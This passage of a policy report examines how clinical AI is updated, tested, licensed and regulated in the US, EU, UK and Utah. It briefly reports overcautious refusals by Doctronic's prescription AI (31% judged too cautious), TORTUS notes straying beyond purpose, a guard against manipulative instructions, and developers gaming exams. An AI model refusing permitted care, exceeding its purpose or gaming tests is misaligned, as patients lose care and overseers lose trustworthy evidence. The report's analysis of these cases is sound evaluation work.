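|---|---|---|
| What the trial studies | One version of the AI | The AI, its users and its method of updating |
| When the AI changes | Between versions | At any time, in response to feedback |
| Testing before release | Held-out cases, then a silent run beside the current version | Automatic tests within limits set in advance, then release to a small share of patients |
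| What a good result supports | Using that version | Continuing to use and update the system in the same way |
| Main danger | The AI becomes outdated | A harmful update reaches patients before anyone notices |

The testing listed for dynamic deployment is one way to make it safe. Rosenthal and colleagues emphasize continuous monitoring more, and their sources of feedback include experiments that compare two versions. Monitoring alone is a weak safeguard against rare harm, as the calculation for 1,000 conversations shows. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* notes that retraining an algorithm partway through a trial calls for closer ethical oversight, because an update could put patients at risk before anyone has validated it.

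An update that passes the saved cases can still fail in other ways. Tests for forgetting, like those in MedEvoEval, would show whether new lessons had made the AI worse at tasks it could already do. Testers should compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could all pass and leave the AI ten points worse than the original.

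Rosenthal and colleagues accept that dynamic deployment would not suit every system, and think the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without human oversight. They also expect tasks with a predictable structure, such as diagnosis from images, to gain less than note-writing. Hospitals often can't retrain the leading LLMs because the companies that own them don't allow it. For an AI that advises on diagnosis or treatment, the most practical arrangement for now is probably to collect feedback continuously but release changes as numbered, tested versions. The case for faster changes is stronger in low-risk work, such as drafting notes that a doctor will check.

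### American rules on updates

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device must normally ask the FDA for permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA explains how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued a new version of this guidance in August 2025. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but the law lets the maker carry out changes that follow an authorised plan without submitting a new application.

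The 2024 text gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, without letting its ability to detect real emergencies fall by more than a set margin. If the retrained version passes the planned tests, the maker can release it. If the new version can also predict instability before it starts, the maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the original plan didn't cover it.

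The FDA recommends comparing each modified version with both the original and the most recent one, which guards against a gradual decline in performance. If an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update. The agency suggests that makers consider how they will monitor the device after an update and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. It is also open to plans for automatic updates, preferably with clear limits on what can change. A plan could therefore cover some forms of dynamic deployment, but not an AI that is free to change in any way.

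These plans do not suit products built on another company's LLM well. The FDA wants them to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, but the maker of a clinical chatbot may not know what its supplier will change next year. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that current quality rules require new testing when a device's design changes, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

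The FDA is looking for ways to fill this gap. In September 2025, it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Medical Device Network reported that the FDA said at the time that static benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance.

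Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA paper's ideas for monitoring, which include repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to a supplier's model, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade would be reasonable for a tool whose mistakes doctors can easily catch, but riskier for a chatbot that decides who needs an ambulance, because monitoring would reveal its mistakes only after patients had followed its advice. Lenz doubts that the FDA would readily agree to the trade, having seen it hold back from similar ones before, and thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

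The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Nick Paul Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the following 12 months include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and draft guidance on generative AI.

The FDA has also hired ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on December 3, 2026. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Useful findings are therefore unlikely before 2028. The FDA's rules cover only software that counts as a medical device, which leaves out many administrative tools and some software that supports doctors' decisions.

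### European rules on monitoring

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices' safety and performance for as long as the devices are in use, and to report serious incidents. These requirements apply to AI software that qualifies as a medical device.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Developers will have to follow a monitoring plan throughout the system's life. Hospitals will have to monitor how the system operates, tell the developer about risks and serious incidents, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act also allows for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it, which is similar to how an American change control plan works.

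An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European hospital that wants its supplier to keep detailed logs or give notice of a new model may have to put those requirements in the contract.

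## Who would run such examinations, and what would they need?

Researchers usually run a test of clinical AI once and publish the results. Licensing exams for doctors are held year after year, with new questions, trained examiners and a pass mark that candidates must reach to practise. An organisation that ran similar exams for AI would have to be independent of the companies selling the products, keep its cases secret, pay people to mark the answers and test each new version of a product.

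### From a research test to a standing examination

An examiner first has to decide whether the candidate is the AI alone or a doctor using it. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment that Nature Medicine published in July 2026, lists eight comparisons between physicians and AI. Three of them also tested physicians who had the AI's help:

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
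|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in top ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

On the six diagnostic vignettes, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than the physicians, but access to it raised their scores by only two points. A hospital that planned to give its doctors such a tool would have learned little from the AI's own score. The models are old and two of the studies used very few cases, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the last two columns.

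Cases are harder to keep secret from an AI developer than from students. UCL can take away its candidates' phones, but most leading models run on their developers' computers, so testing one over the internet means sending the developer every case. The examiner would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the cases, or a copy of the model on computers the examiner controls. Examiners should also retire cases regularly, as LiveClin's designers plan to do. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends automatic item generation, in which software writes new questions of predictable difficulty. This method should work better for exam questions than for consultations, where changing one symptom can make the diagnosis obvious or the expected treatment dangerous.

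Realistic cases come from patients' records, which hospitals must keep private. A hospital can remove names, alter dates and let only approved researchers see the records. It reveals less about patients if it runs the model on its own systems and releases only the scores, although the developer of a commercial model would have to agree.

An examiner needs a pass mark, whereas a research team can report that a model completed 46% of its tasks and let readers judge whether that is good enough. A simple average is a poor basis for a pass mark, because some errors should mean failure whatever the total. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, although language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose.

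The pass mark should also take account of how well people do the same work. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, gives an example in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Some experts thought an AI that transcribes consultations should make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. The group preferred a standard that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are.

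Finally, the developer must leave the model unchanged until the examiner has finished. The certificate should name that version, and a later version would need at least a shorter retest.

### What would it cost?

Physicians' time is likely to be the largest expense. The study of AMIE's treatment plans needed 600 consultations with actors, all of which specialists then had to rate, and NOHARM's experts made 12,747 ratings, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The doctors' checks on LiveClin cost about $30 per case, which works out at only $24 an hour, so the same work would cost far more where physicians earn more.

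Suppose an examination has 200 cases and each system attempts every case three times. A consultation takes an actor 20 minutes, and two physicians each spend 15 minutes marking it. If actors cost $30 an hour and physicians $150, one sitting would cost:

| Method | Actors | Physicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, with physicians marking everything | $6,000 | $45,000 | $51,000 |
| Actors and an LLM judge, with physicians marking 10% | $6,000 | $4,500 | $10,500 |
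| Simulated patients and an LLM judge, with physicians marking 10% | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

These invented figures exclude the costs of computing, writing the cases and managing the examination. On these assumptions, automatic marking saves $40,500 and replacing the actors saves only another $6,000. An examiner with a limited budget should therefore automate the marking first and keep the actors, since scores with simulated patients may not reliably predict results with people. Simulated patients would be more useful for routine retests, especially if a developer releases a new version every month.

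The AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, has £3.6 million over three years, which gives a rough idea of what a whole programme costs. If it took seven products a year, as it did in its second phase, that would be about £170,000 per product. Some of the money pays for working out how existing rules apply to AI, which an examination board would not have to do.

### Who could run it?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each tested their own systems, in HealthBench, SDBench and Google's studies with actors. The dispute over OpenEvidence showed that hospitals and sellers of clinical products can also have a stake in the results. Stanford researchers built MedAgentBench, NOHARM and PhysicianBench, which mainly rank other organisations' models, though academics also benefit when others adopt their tests.

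These interests don't make the results wrong, but whoever builds a test chooses the cases and the scoring, and may be able to leave a disappointing result unpublished.

| Possible examiner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Can require developers to take part and restrict products that fail | Often have power only over software that counts as a medical device |
| Hospital groups | Have the records, the clinicians and the software the AI would work with | May develop competing products, and their patients may be unusual |
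| Universities | Have designed many of the existing tests | Depend on grants, and gain credit by publishing material that should stay secret |
| Medical journals | Can insist on better methods before publishing | See a study only after the testing is over |
| Professional boards | Know how to protect exam questions and set pass marks | Have examined people, not software |
| Developers | Have money and full access to their models | Would be marking their own products |

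Dividing the work among several bodies would make sense. A professional board could hold the cases and set the pass mark, hospitals could supply records and run the tests, and a regulator could decide what happens to a product that fails. Developers could pay fees into a common fund, but they should not choose their examiner, because examiners who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

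In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) could contribute to such examinations. It supports the national licensing exam, and its member boards license and discipline doctors (Sherman, 2026, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*). The FSMB has also set up an AI workgroup that covers, among other things, systems that act with little or no supervision. But the national exam has had no patient actors since 2020, so the federation would have to rebuild that part.

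### Licensing an AI like a doctor

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing AI in much the same way as doctors. They note that most of the AI tools the FDA has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks. LLMs do many kinds of work, so the licence would specify which work a system may do.

A table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out steps for licensing a clinical AI. The AI would pass national exams in particular abilities, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify its tasks, its patients and its degree of independence, and each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow. The AI would take updated tests every year. A licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and would publish these decisions.

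Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in JAMA in April 2026 for AI that works with little supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI should first score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for particular work in a particular setting, and the licence would have to be renewed every year or two. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would oversee this.

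Few leading models would fail the exam in this proposal, since they already score above 90% on similar questions. Most of the unsafe systems would therefore have to be caught during the supervised period, at some risk to patients. An interactive exam between the two stages could reveal many of their faults first.

The proposals also raise the question of what to license. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes Bressman's version as a licence for the base model. Bergman argues that the clinical risk depends on how a clinic deploys the model. The harness experiments support Bergman, because the same model did better or worse depending on the software around it. Approval by each hospital would cover part of what a base-model licence misses, if hospitals had the staff to do it properly.

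Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that software can't take on a professional's ethical duties, and that AI companies are trying to avoid the liability clinicians bear. Bressman and colleagues would make developers liable for more of the harm as their systems gained independence, which would answer the objection about liability. The objection about ethical duties is harder to answer, because a doctor who could lose a career has a personal reason to be careful, while suspending an AI's licence affects only its developer and users. A suspension would also remove the same system from every clinic at once.

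Other proposals would give AI more freedom. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model law for American states, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a board that needs a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do. This voting rule would make it hard to tighten the rules after an AI had harmed patients.

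### Two regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes let officials gather evidence before they write permanent rules. The British and Utah schemes differ most in whether the AI could affect a patient's treatment:

| | UK AI Airlock, second phase | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What officials allowed | Tests kept apart from patient care | Prescription renewals for real patients |
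| Number of products | Seven, from 51 applications | One |
| What the tests measured | Varied by product, such as invented content in medical notes | Approval rates, agreement with physicians and technical success |
| Who produced the evidence | The companies, with MHRA support and expert workshops | Doctronic and its physicians |
| What officials received or published | A public report with recommendations | Monthly company reports and public summaries |

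Three of the seven Airlock products went through virtual and "real-world" testing, and the other four took part only in workshops. One of the three was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes notes. Its developers tested two safety mechanisms. One removes invented content, and it worked in both settings. The other was meant to stop users manipulating the system with malicious instructions. It kept TORTUS closer to its intended purpose in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system.

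The MHRA also reports that about 39% of real-world notes went beyond TORTUS's intended purpose without guardrails, and 20% did with them. This fall is hard to explain, given that the second mechanism had no effect, unless another safeguard caused it. A hospital would want to know before using the product that a fifth of the notes still went beyond its intended purpose with guardrails in place.

Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the programme independently. Participants were satisfied with the testing but wanted clearer regulatory guidance from it. Testing had lasted about five months, but technical experts thought it should last six to 12. The Airlock has since opened a separate scheme for mental health products, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

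Utah's agreement with Doctronic began in January 2026 and lasts 12 months. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for 192 listed drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances.

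A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. Doctronic checks a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Supervision loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
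2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's plan lists benchmarks for each phase, such as agreement with physicians and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's review, but it sets no passing threshold for any of them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because a second review after a disagreement can only raise it. The physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious.

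About three months into the scheme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, some weaknesses when testers tried to misuse the system, and no robust evidence of benefit yet. These results are weak evidence about unsupervised use because a physician approved every renewal. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%.

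The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it recommended suspending the scheme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the law lets the state waive rules temporarily, under close monitoring, to gather data. Officials and the board have since formed a working group. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists changes that include outside validation of the company's data, stronger requirements for health records and the removal of one drug. These changes address weaknesses that the state could have asked the board about before any patient used the system.

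### Practical objections

In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) calls the NYU team's study obsolete because the researchers finished testing in February 2026 and the journal published the results in June. This is a fair complaint about journals, but a standing examination could avoid most of the delay. Reviewers could approve the method once, and the examiner could then post each new result within days, with the date and model version. Tests with actors would take longer, perhaps weeks.

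Developers may also train their systems for an examination they know. This is harmless, or even useful, if they can pass only by improving care. An AI that learns to ask about allergies because examiners check for it will also ask real patients. But developers might instead improve whatever earns marks without helping patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Keeping the cases secret doesn't solve this problem, so the examiner would have to check from time to time that systems with higher marks also produce better results for patients.

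Small hospitals can't afford an examination like this for every product, so they would have to share one, but each would still need a local check. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting dangerous infections, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of 100 past cases, the check would take about 17 hours. It could reveal missing data or frequent mistakes, but not rare harm.

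Demanding tests could also keep useful tools from people who have no good alternative. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. For them, the fair comparison may be between an imperfect AI and no care. Utah's phases are a reasonable compromise because patients can use the system while physicians check its decisions. But this compromise needs targets that the AI must meet before supervision loosens, and evidence that patients benefit. Without these, officials can't tell whether the delay or the AI is doing more harm.
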